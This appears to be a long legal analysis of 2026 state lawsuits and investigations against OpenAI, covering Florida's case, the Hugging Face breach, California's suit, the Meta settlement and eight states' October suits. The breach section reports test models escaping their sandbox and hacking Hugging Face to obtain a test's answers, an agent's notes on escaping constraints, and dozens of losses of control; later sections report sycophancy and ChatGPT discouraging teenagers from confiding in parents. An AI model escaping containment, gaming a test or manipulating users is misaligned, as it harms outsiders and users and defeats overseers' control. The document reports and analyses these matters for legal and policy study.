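Florida also cites Altman's earlier disputes at Loopt, his first company, and at the start-up investor Y Combinator. Courts generally exclude evidence of past bad behavior if its only purpose is to suggest that the person behaved badly again. Florida also quotes Altman's early warnings that AI might wipe out humanity. By themselves, warnings about superhuman machines in 2015 don't show that he knew in 2024 that a chatbot would encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts.

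Altman may first argue that a Florida court has no power over him. He lives in California, and Florida courts usually won't hear a case against an out-of-state executive for work he did elsewhere on his company's behalf. They make an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct, which may explain why the complaint stresses his personal decisions. That exception also makes it more puzzling that the state left him out of the fraud count.

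### The criminal investigation

Another part of Uthmeier's office, the Office of Statewide Prosecution, is running a criminal investigation of OpenAI alongside the lawsuit. It opened the investigation after an initial review of the Florida State University gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as Criminal Probe Continues* dates the investigation's announcement to 21 April 2026.

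Under Florida law, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the one who commits it. Attorney General James Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). Prosecutors cannot charge ChatGPT, because it isn't a person. Aiding a crime ordinarily requires an intention to help it happen, so they would have to show that someone at OpenAI had that intention, or persuade a court that a company can be guilty without it. Uthmeier called the inquiry "uncharted territory", according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*.

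The prosecutors' subpoena suggests they are looking for people who knew about such risks. They demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for organisation charts and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT, as of three dates, the last being the day of the shooting.

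The civil complaint cites a lawsuit by a victim's widow as its source for most of the gunman's conversations, although the state's prosecutors had already reviewed the logs. Florida alleges that he discussed earlier attacks and asked practical questions that should have raised concern. The widow's suit is a separate federal case, in which she is contesting OpenAI's free-speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

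On 1 June, Florida described the criminal investigation as ongoing, and the coverage of the state's later court filings mentions no charges. The investigation could slow the civil case, because employees who fear prosecution can refuse to testify and OpenAI could ask the judge to pause the lawsuit until the prosecutors finish.

### The request to halt new models

On 28 September, less than three weeks after news that the case was returning to state court, Florida asked for a temporary injunction. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, it wants the court to order OpenAI to:

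- stop developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT
- stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
- stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
- stop ChatGPT from using first-person language and from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged

The order would cover Altman as well, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

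In June, Florida had not specifically asked for an order on model development or for a ban on minors. It has also added a different kind of evidence. Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that the motion lists cases in which OpenAI's models bypassed restrictions, including the Hugging Face hack, unauthorised access to an Australian government health site and attempts on US government websites. Florida also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour. Most of those examined so far had caused no known harm outside the companies.

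A party seeking a temporary injunction in Florida normally has to show that it has a substantial likelihood of winning the case, that there would be irreparable harm without the order, that later damages or another remedy would not be adequate, and that the order would benefit the public interest. Florida courts tend to presume irreparable harm when the state is enforcing a statute that provides for injunctions, so the state's main obstacle is showing a substantial likelihood of winning. That likelihood varies greatly from one request to the next.

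An order against misleading safety claims would fit the lawsuit well and require little change from OpenAI, but an order on new models would fit badly. The consumer statute applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, offering, providing or distributing goods and services. A company that trains a model and keeps it in-house has not obviously done any of these. Florida can also argue public nuisance, since a model can hack outsiders before any consumer has used it. But Florida would have to show a threat to its own residents, and the reported victims were mostly elsewhere. A county judge would also be regulating research in California, and would have to decide who counts as independent and which guardrails are good enough.

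To enforce the ban on minors, OpenAI would need to check the age of every user in Florida, and the ban would cut teenagers off from homework help as well as dangerous conversations. In August 2025 a federal judge denied a similar request from Uthmeier to order Snapchat to keep children off its service, because the Florida law behind the request was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). That ruling doesn't settle the OpenAI motion, which relies on general consumer law instead of that statute, but OpenAI can raise much the same free-speech objection.

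Florida argues that OpenAI has already agreed with it. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state's lawyers wrote, and Uthmeier invited Altman to join the state's request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. This helps Florida show that a pause is feasible, but it also lets OpenAI argue that a court order is unnecessary.

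OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to the lawsuit by telling Axios that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", and that OpenAI wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". This objection has some merit, since an order against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to continue. But in the remarks Axios quoted, Pusateri did not address the requests about children or misleading claims, which OpenAI could comply with regardless of what its competitors do.

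Searches up to early December 2026 found no ruling on the motion and no court filing in which OpenAI opposes it.

### Suing alone

The states behind the June subpoena are collecting evidence before they decide whether to sue, while Florida sued first and will have to get much of its evidence through the court. Acting alone let Florida move faster and choose its own claims, including product liability and nuisance, which a coalition might have dropped to keep cautious members. Florida also controls any settlement. But suing first gave OpenAI an early chance to attack the complaint, and a dispute over which court should hear the case took up most of the summer.

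A joint inquiry would probably not have produced the September motion. Forty offices would have struggled to agree on asking a court to stop a company from building models, and a coalition negotiating over documents has little reason to ask for that. If the judge grants even part of Florida's request, other states could make similar ones. If the judge denies it on the ground that consumer law does not cover model development, the ruling would help OpenAI in later cases, though a Florida trial judge's decision would not bind courts elsewhere.

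It is unknown whether Florida also belongs to the June coalition. No report lists the members, and Florida announced its suit before the subpoena. The suit would not have prevented Florida from joining.

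## The states' inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

On 3 August 2026, the attorneys general of Florida and 14 other states wrote to Sam Altman about an experimental OpenAI model that had broken into the computers of Hugging Face and other organisations during a test in July. Alabama issued a subpoena later in August, and Florida cited the breach in its September motion. Earlier state complaints were mostly about what chatbots tell their users. The breach does not fit easily under consumer-protection law because it could harm people who had never used ChatGPT.

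### The incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it disclosed that an AI agent, a program in which a model carries out a task by itself, had broken into its systems. The company did not yet know whose model was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

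On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible for the breach. It had been testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. They also used four accounts on four other online services.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

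### The letter of 3 August

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led the letter. Fourteen other attorneys general signed it: six from the South (Florida, Texas, Alabama, Arkansas, Oklahoma and South Carolina), four from the Midwest (Nebraska, Kansas, Missouri and Indiana), three from the West (Utah, Idaho and Montana) and Pennsylvania's. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, lists Alaska instead of Arkansas, but Tim Griffin, the attorney general of Arkansas, signed the letter.

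The letter sent by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) relies on public reporting, much of it by Reuters. OpenAI's later account confirms a good deal of that reporting.

| What the attorneys general claimed | What OpenAI wrote on 26 August |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ran the test without guardrails and failed to confirm that the environment was isolated | It had tested the environment, but had not applied the monitoring and other safeguards it uses elsewhere |
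| The agent broke into Hugging Face to steal an answer key | The agents were looking for solutions to the test |
| OpenAI learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI | An OpenAI security alert on 19 July led staff to the activity, and they connected it to Hugging Face the next day |
| OpenAI had earlier warnings, including an agent's notes on escaping its constraints | A team saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, and some early signs should have prompted a faster response |

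The two accounts of the discovery are compatible, since Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach three days before OpenAI's alert. But the alert matters to OpenAI because it suggests that the company's monitoring eventually worked.

Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) presents the letter as a demand for transparency, and Bird accused OpenAI of playing down the breach. Yet the attorneys general asked OpenAI no questions and set no date for a reply. They made three demands, all to take effect immediately:

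1. Preserve 11 categories of material, including records of the breach, earlier intrusions by OpenAI's models, the policies for testing them safely and any staff complaints about safeguards.
2. Make sure that nobody at OpenAI suffers for protected whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activity.
3. Stop internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking, until OpenAI shows that it can run them "in a controlled and responsible way".

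The first demand has the most legal weight because courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence once it should expect a lawsuit. After this letter, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it didn't expect one.

The third demand is not binding without a court order, and obeying it could make AI less safe. OpenAI runs these tests to learn how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs before release. A developer that stopped testing would know less about the models it was selling. The attorneys general allowed for this by making the halt conditional, but they did not say what evidence would satisfy them or who would judge it. OpenAI had already begun stopping runs of this particular test on 19 July, two weeks before the letter.

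### The August signatories and the June coalition

New York and Colorado, which the best reporting identifies as the leaders of the June investigation, did not sign the August letter. Both have Democratic attorneys general, whereas State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency* describes all 15 signatories as Republicans. The 2025 letters on chatbots had leaders from both parties, including South Carolina and Pennsylvania, which also signed the August letter.

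The party split may mean less than it appears to. California and Delaware, which also have Democratic attorneys general, later opened their own inquiries into the breach. The June coalition has never published its membership, so any of the 15 may belong to it. The subjects also differ, since Tom's Hardware describes the June subpoena as being about OpenAI's potential impact on users.

### Alabama's subpoena

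Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued his subpoena on 20 August and announced it four days later. *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, which OpenAI had to answer by 10 a.m. on 14 September. Unlike the June subpoena, it is public.

The letter had asked OpenAI to keep its records, and Alabama now required the company to hand them over. An OpenAI representative also had to swear that the company had concealed nothing. Several requests went further than the letter:

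- the names of everyone involved in the breach or in the tests that led to it
- every network, account and computer system involved
- documents showing the damage that anyone suffered
- the names of all staff who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, with their complaints

The last of these has no date limit and isn't confined to the July test. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* suggests that it works together with the letter's demand to protect whistleblowers. The request would help the state find witnesses, and complaints from before July could show that OpenAI knew its testing was unsafe. But to answer it, OpenAI would have to compile a list of its internal critics, some of whom may not want a state to have their names. Alabama's subpoena doesn't protect them, so they would have to rely on whistleblower laws and the letter, which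 isn't binding.

The Next Web also points out that none of the requests mentions Alabama's consumers or residents. OpenAI could argue from this that the investigation is outside the state's authority. Alabama could reply that OpenAI sells its services there, and that the state can't know whether the breach affected residents until it sees the documents. That reply is probably enough for an investigation, but a lawsuit would need a clearer connection to the state.

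Ashley Taylor, a lawyer at Troutman Pepper Locke, expected Alabama to share OpenAI's answers with other states, according to the firm's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack*.

A search found no published reply from OpenAI to the subpoena. When the subpoena became public, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told TechCrunch that the company was reviewing the incident and would share a technical report with the relevant government authorities and the public. OpenAI published that report on 26 August, together with the account quoted above. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published their own investigation the same day.

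OpenAI's account includes some of what Alabama asked for, such as which safeguards were missing, but not the staff names or internal complaints. The states can also use it as evidence more easily than Florida can use its press articles, because a company's own statements are generally admissible against it. OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot".

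The company has since required monitoring of its more capable models whenever they use tools in tests or in training by trial and error. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This partly meets the 15 states' demand for controlled testing.

### Which laws fit

The letter accuses OpenAI of possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy laws but names no statute. Alabama chose its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which lists specific banned practices and adds a general ban on "unconscionable, false, misleading, or deceptive" acts in trade. The act has no general ban on unfair practices, so Alabama's most natural claim is deception.

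The 15 attorneys general, however, quoted no safety promise from OpenAI before the breach, and none of Alabama's requests is specifically about marketing. Alabama may not need to ask about it, since it can read OpenAI's public promises and use the subpoena to find out whether they were true. If OpenAI had promised to monitor its models closely during testing, for example, its admission that its monitors were not running on these tests would cast doubt on that promise.

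It is less clear whether such a promise matters to customers. A parent choosing a homework chatbot probably doesn't think about how OpenAI isolates its test machines. A hospital that lets OpenAI's agents into its network might care a great deal, but some consumer statutes mainly protect household buyers. Even a successful deception claim would be about what OpenAI's customers believed, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face did not result from trust in an advertisement.

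In states whose laws cover unfairness, an unfairness claim describes the harm better. Hugging Face's users could not reasonably have avoided an attack by a company they had no dealings with. There is also some precedent for protecting people who were never customers. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Neovi, whose website let fraudsters create cheques drawn on strangers' bank accounts. But Neovi offered a service to the public, while OpenAI was testing a model it had not sold to anyone, so a state would have to persuade a court that testing is part of the trade in AI models. That reasonably describes the business, but it would bring a lot of private research under consumer law. The state would also have to show substantial injury to consumers, and the published accounts mainly describe injury to a business.

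Computer-crime law fits the victim better, because it protects whoever owns the computer. But these laws generally require someone to have knowingly or intentionally accessed a system without permission, and no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI told the models to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors would have to show that an employee knew what was happening and let it continue, or persuade a court to treat the model's purpose as the company's. The main federal hacking law also lets victims sue for their losses, but it excludes claims over negligently designed software, which would give OpenAI an obvious defence.

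The Alabama Attorney General called the incident a "Massive Artificial Intelligence Data Breach" in his announcement, but the subpoena cites no data-breach statute. Such laws mostly require the organisation that held personal information to notify the people affected, which here would be Hugging Face, the victim. They would fit OpenAI better if its models had exposed the data of OpenAI's own customers.

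Ordinary negligence may be the most natural claim, but it belongs first to the companies whose systems the models entered. Hugging Face has been conciliatory in public. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in a comment OpenAI published with its first disclosure.

### California's lawsuit

California, which did not sign the August letter, has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball noted in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the FTC was also reported to be investigating by then. On 2 November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware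 had served its own subpoena. California sued in San Francisco on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* combines two legal theories. One is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured customers and the public that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while failing to follow its own policies. These alleged assurances supply the misleading promise that the August letter lacked. The case will depend heavily on their wording, because OpenAI says it was already monitoring many of its training runs, which would be consistent with a promise to monitor many runs but not with a promise to monitor all of them.

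The other theory is public nuisance, which doesn't require the people at risk to have bought anything. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. But those companies had sold and advertised the paint, and California now wants to apply the theory to research.

A nuisance order is meant to remove a continuing danger, so California also has to show that the risk outlasted July. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those incidents could range from minor rule-breaking to serious attacks, and the state says OpenAI has refused to give details of all of them. It accuses the company of "stonewalling" by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

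California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged conduct. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He cited the reports OpenAI had published and said the company had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. OpenAI had used the same word about the June investigation.

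## The Meta settlement as a model for the states

No state has yet taken a chatbot company to trial, but in August 2026 four states took Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to trial over harm to young users. Eight days later, Meta agreed to pay a much larger group of states at least $12 billion and to change its apps. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Several writers who follow the OpenAI cases treat the Meta case as a model. The legal claims are similar, but the evidence differs, and some of the remedies would do little for a chatbot's users.

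### From investigation to settlement

A group of attorneys general announced the Meta investigation two months after the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal research that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. Eight states led it, including California, Florida and Kentucky. In October 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta on the same day. Thirty-three filed a joint complaint in federal court, and the other nine filed their own, mostly in state courts.

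| Stage | Date | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| States announce the investigation | 18 November 2021 | |
| 42 attorneys general sue | 24 October 2023 | 23 months |
| Judge decides which of the joint claims can proceed | 15 October 2024 | 12 months |
| Trial opens in Oakland, California | 18 August 2026 | 22 months |
| Settlement | 26 August 2026 | 8 days |

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first in a bellwether, a test case that helps the other parties judge what their claims are worth. The trial was expected to last through October, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the settlement on the day the parties filed it, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), although some reports from that week describe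 it as awaiting court approval.

Meta had a strong reason to settle, since the four states were seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). The sum was large because states count penalties per violation and Meta has millions of young users. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, argued in a panel discussion that Meta also wanted to spare its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, from testifying (Hendrix, 2026, *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*).

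### The money

Meta will pay the $12 billion over ten years. It will owe about $5 billion more if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept equivalent limits on teenagers and make comparable payments. These sums add up to the "up to $17 billion" in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Some reports give $18 billion, which includes a separate settlement with Texas for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

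The main settlement covers the District of Columbia, three territories and every state except Texas, New Mexico and Florida. Florida had helped lead the investigation but sued Meta on its own in 2023, much as it later did with OpenAI. Ten of the 51 participants had not joined the October 2023 suits. They had good reason to join at the end, since doing so brought a share of the money and took little work.

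California expects to receive between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion, and its legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of it. The settlement suggests uses such as youth mental health programmes, but Matthew Lawrence, another member of Hendrix's panel, pointed out that states can spend the money on anything their own laws allow. He recalled that some of the tobacco companies' settlement money went to police gymnasiums.

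News From The States reports that state officials call the deal the biggest consumer-protection win since the tobacco settlements of the 1990s. Meta can afford it. The guaranteed payments average $1.2 billion a year, about 0.6% of the company's 2025 revenue. All 51 participants together will get about 6% of what four of them had sought at trial.

New Mexico, which sued separately in December 2023, won much more per resident. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. In August a judge ordered another $567 million in relief. Some coverage of the OpenAI suits cites the $942 million total as the states' win against Meta, but it is for New Mexico alone. It comes to about $440 per resident, compared with roughly $40 to $55 for California. But Meta can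 appeal the New Mexico judgment, whereas it has already accepted the settlement with the other group of states.

### What Meta has to change

Most of the product changes are due within six months. According to the California Attorney General and Bansal and Hendrix, the main terms are:

- By default, users under 18 get two hours a day and cannot use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these limits.
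- Meta silences notifications to these users by default at night and during the school day.
- It hides counts of likes from them and removes filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- Teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalised.
- Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.
- Within a year, it must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart, and meet set thresholds for accuracy.
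- It must not make false or misleading statements about its safety features.

If the rival companies accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. The auditor can see internal documents and raw data, interview staff, and report concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorney general offices. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations don't bind the company. The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents may never see the results.

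Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, also on Hendrix's panel, said the settlement largely failed to address the algorithms that choose what teenagers see. Few people change a default setting, so most will keep the personalised feed. Lawrence worried that the auditor would check whether Meta had installed the time limits without measuring whether compulsive use had fallen. Cooper thought the auditor's work plan could still include such measurements, although the settlement doesn't require them. Jain objected that the deal relies too much on parents. That criticism is fair for the new supervision tools, but the time limits apply even if a parent does nothing.

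### The claims that carried over

In Calvert's summary, the states alleged that Meta deceived the public about the risks of its platforms, unfairly used features that induced compulsive use in minors, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) find claims closely resembling all three in the suits that eight states filed in October.

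To support the deception claim, the states compared Meta's public assurances with what it knew internally. Meta published figures showing that harmful posts made up a tiny share of what people viewed, while its own surveys found that a much larger share of users had recently come across such posts. Both results could be true, since one counts views and the other counts people, but the states argued that Meta had given the public only the reassuring one. States could make a similar comparison for OpenAI's age prediction. OpenAI tells parents on its help page that the system makes mistakes, but not how often.

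The unfairness claim against Meta concerned features such as endless feeds and notifications. In similar claims about chatbots, states point to sycophancy and the imitation of human feeling. The claim about children's data needs the least change, because the federal children's privacy law applies to both social media and chatbots. As in Florida's case, the hard part would be proving that OpenAI knew which users were children.

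Commentators disagree a little about which Meta case is the precedent. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, points to the multistate settlement, while *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026), a repost from the newsletter Platformer, names New Mexico's case as the template. New Mexico's is the better legal model because jurors there accepted the deception claim. The settlement shows that Meta preferred paying to risking a verdict, but no court decided whether the claims were right.

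That difference also affects what a state can demand. Calvert cites critics who say that some of the changes Meta accepted would violate the First Amendment if a statute required them. A company can agree to terms that a judge might refuse to order, so the states cannot assume that winning at trial would get them a night block on ChatGPT.

### Social networks and chatbots

Meta's apps mostly carry users' posts. Section 230, a federal law, largely protects online services from liability for such posts, so the states built their case on Meta's own statements and design choices. ChatGPT writes its own answers, so a state can base its claims on the answers themselves. That should make the chatbot cases easier to explain to a jury. OpenAI will probably respond that the answers are protected speech, an argument Newsroom America also expects.

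The evidence of harm also differs. The states alleged that Meta's apps worsened the mental health of many teenagers, who were also affected by school, family and the rest of their lives. Surveys can show that heavy users are unhappier, but it is hard to prove that Instagram made a particular teenager depressed. In a chatbot case, there may be a complete log of what a person wrote before a death and what the software replied. A log is much more vivid evidence and can show exactly where a safeguard failed. It still doesn't settle causation, since OpenAI can argue that the person was in crisis before opening ChatGPT. A few dozen terrible conversations are also little evidence of how often the product harms people. An unfairness claim can succeed on serious harm to a few people, but a state that wants penalties covering millions of users will need broader data.

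A financial motive to prolong use is harder to show in OpenAI's case. Meta sells advertisements, so it usually earns more when people scroll for longer. OpenAI has mostly sold subscriptions, and a subscriber who uses ChatGPT more costs it more in computing. A state could answer that people who depend on a product are less likely to cancel it. The advertisements in ChatGPT also bring OpenAI's incentives closer to Meta's.

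The states also knew more about Meta at the start than they did about OpenAI. Haugen's documents were public before the states announced their Meta investigation, and after suing they could demand many more. Arturo Béjar, who had worked on child safety at Meta, testified at the trial. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the October suits against OpenAI draw on a shared set of chat logs and whistleblower accounts that is limited for now. This is the clearest reservation in the commentary about comparing the two cases, though a search found no writer who rejects the comparison outright. The June subpoena could supply much of the missing evidence if it produces internal measurements of sycophancy or of missed alerts, but New York would need an arrangement with the October states before it could share them.

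Only some of the remedies in the Meta settlement would work for a chatbot. Age checks would transfer easily, because OpenAI already estimates users' ages and a court could set a maximum error rate. The auditor would also transfer easily, and would give states something close to the independent audits they asked for in their December 2025 letter. It would have to repeat its tests whenever OpenAI changed the model.

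A daily time limit would help less, because it suits harm that builds up over hours of scrolling, and ChatGPT can give dangerous advice in the first five minutes. Limiting the length of a single conversation might help more, since OpenAI's safeguards can weaken in long ones.

Sycophancy is the most difficult feature to restrict by court order. Meta can hide like counts by changing a setting, and anyone with a teenager's account can check that they are gone. A model's tendency to flatter comes from its training and varies between conversations, so a judge would have to order a result, such as a maximum rate of agreement with delusional statements on an agreed test. The Meta settlement offers some precedent with its numerical targets for age checks and response times, but both sides would have to agree on who writes the test and how to stop OpenAI from training the model to pass it.

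The clause about Meta's rivals may interest OpenAI more than any other. A similar clause would partly address OpenAI's objection to being singled out, because the company could accept some limits immediately and stricter ones once Google, Anthropic and others had agreed to them. It would also benefit the states by extending the terms to companies they had not sued. Lawrence called the Meta version a "Trojan horse" because it lets a large company help write the rules and could raise barriers for new competitors. The risk seems greater in AI, where a small developer may be unable to afford an auditor and an age-checking system.

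### How long a case against OpenAI could take

The Meta case took four years and nine months from the announcement of the investigation to the settlement. At that pace, the coalition that subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 would sue in May 2028 and settle in March 2031.

The OpenAI investigation could go faster than the Meta one. Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not get the five to seven years that social media companies had to work out how to treat teenagers. Some of the legal questions in the Meta case were new, and judges can now draw on its rulings. The October suits came only four months after the subpoena, though nothing public shows that they grew out of the June investigation. But the states already had leaked research when they began the Meta investigation, and a fight over OpenAI's training records could easily add a year.

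A state acting alone may also get a result sooner. New Mexico went from complaint to verdict in about 27 months, while the four states in Oakland waited almost 34 months for their trial to begin. Zweifel-Keegan thinks the October states filed separately because they want local juries. If one of their cases moves as fast as New Mexico's, a jury would reach a verdict on OpenAI's safety claims around the start of 2029.

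## Eight states sue OpenAI in October 2026

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege, but have not yet proved, that the company promoted ChatGPT as safe while it harmed children and misled adults. Reuters called the suits the most significant coordinated state action yet against an AI company, according to Stanciuc.

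### Separate courts and shared lawyers

Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states share counsel and that long passages of the complaints are identical. The claims still differ somewhat from state to state.

| State | Court | Reported differences |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Maricopa County Superior Court | None; relies on consumer-protection law |
| Arkansas | Faulkner County Circuit Court | Children's and teenagers' privacy law; negligence, public nuisance and defective design |
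| Idaho | Ada County District Court | None reported |
| Iowa | Polk County District Court | Extra penalties for harm to older people; a separate count on testing AI agents |
| Kansas | Shawnee County District Court | None reported |
| Montana | Lewis and Clark County District Court | Consumer privacy law |
| Nebraska | Buffalo County District Court | A law on designing online services for minors |
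| West Virginia | Mason County Circuit Court | None reported |

According to Zweifel-Keegan, the attorneys general filed separately because they want local juries. Some of the courts they chose fit that explanation. Arkansas, Nebraska and West Virginia all sued in a smaller county than the one that contains the state capital, as Florida had in June. The explanation fits Iowa less well, because its Consumer Fraud Act treats the attorney general's suits as equitable proceedings, which a judge normally decides without a jury.

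The states probably also wanted to stay out of federal court. The 33 states that jointly sued Meta had to use a federal court because no single state's courts were a natural place for all of their claims. When a state sues alone in its own courts, the case is hard to move to federal court. Companies often move cases there by showing that the two sides are citizens of different states, but federal law doesn't treat a state as a citizen of any state. OpenAI would therefore need to show that a claim depends on federal law. It tried this against Florida, but the federal court sent that case back to state court about a month before the eight states filed.

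Arkansas, at least, chose to sue at home. In June it had sued the game platform Roblox and the chat service Discord under the same state consumer statute, but in Los Angeles (Arkansas Attorney General, *Complaint for Damages*, 2026).

Sharing lawyers makes eight cases affordable. One team can draft the common allegations, hire the experts and prepare questions for the same OpenAI witnesses, which matters to consumer-protection divisions that may have only a handful of staff. The states also get eight chances to win a ruling that pushes OpenAI towards a settlement. However, the cases also share weaknesses. If a judge in Idaho rejects a passage of the complaint, OpenAI can cite that ruling to a judge in Montana who is considering the same wording. The Montana judge could still disagree, but would need a reason to do so.

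### Safety claims and hidden design

Arizona's complaint gives the clearest outline of the shared case. Zweifel-Keegan sorts its allegations into five groups: false safety claims, hidden manipulative design, an unsafe product, unlicensed professional advice and undisclosed testing failures. The claims about the product and the advice are based on unfairness, and the rest are based on deception. The title of the Arizona Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, suggests that the state emphasizes deception.

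Arizona alleges that OpenAI made false statements about ChatGPT's safety, its suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its App Store age ratings. The claim about age ratings seems the most promising for the states, because a parent sees the rating just before downloading the app and may rely on it. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints challenge both a 12+ and a 13+ rating. There are probably two ratings because Apple replaced its 12+ category with 13+ in 2025.

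Apple bases an app's rating on the developer's answers to a questionnaire, so the states will want to see OpenAI's answers. If OpenAI told Apple that sexual or violent material was rare in the app when its own tests had found a lot of it, the states would have a conventional false-statement case. If OpenAI answered honestly and Apple's categories don't suit chatbots, the claim would be much weaker.

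Other evidence is weakest on materiality because it has less to do with anyone's decision to use ChatGPT. The states cite OpenAI's non-profit status, which they say it has largely abandoned, and a pledge of computing power for safety research, which they say it didn't keep. Few parents can have let a child use ChatGPT because of how OpenAI allocated its computing power. The states also rely on whistleblowers, who could be more useful if they can say what OpenAI's managers knew about a danger when the company was telling parents the product was safe.

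Arizona alleges that OpenAI concealed its use of "dark patterns", designs that steer people into behaviour they would not otherwise choose. The state's examples are sycophancy and anthropomorphism (making software seem human), both of which it says OpenAI used to make people dependent on ChatGPT.

Arizona's most troubling allegation in this part of the case is that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, authorities or friends (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A jury would probably condemn this more readily than flattery, because it is hard to see how the secrecy benefits the teenager. OpenAI could answer that such replies are rare failures that break its own rules. Arizona would then need enough conversation logs to show how often they happen.

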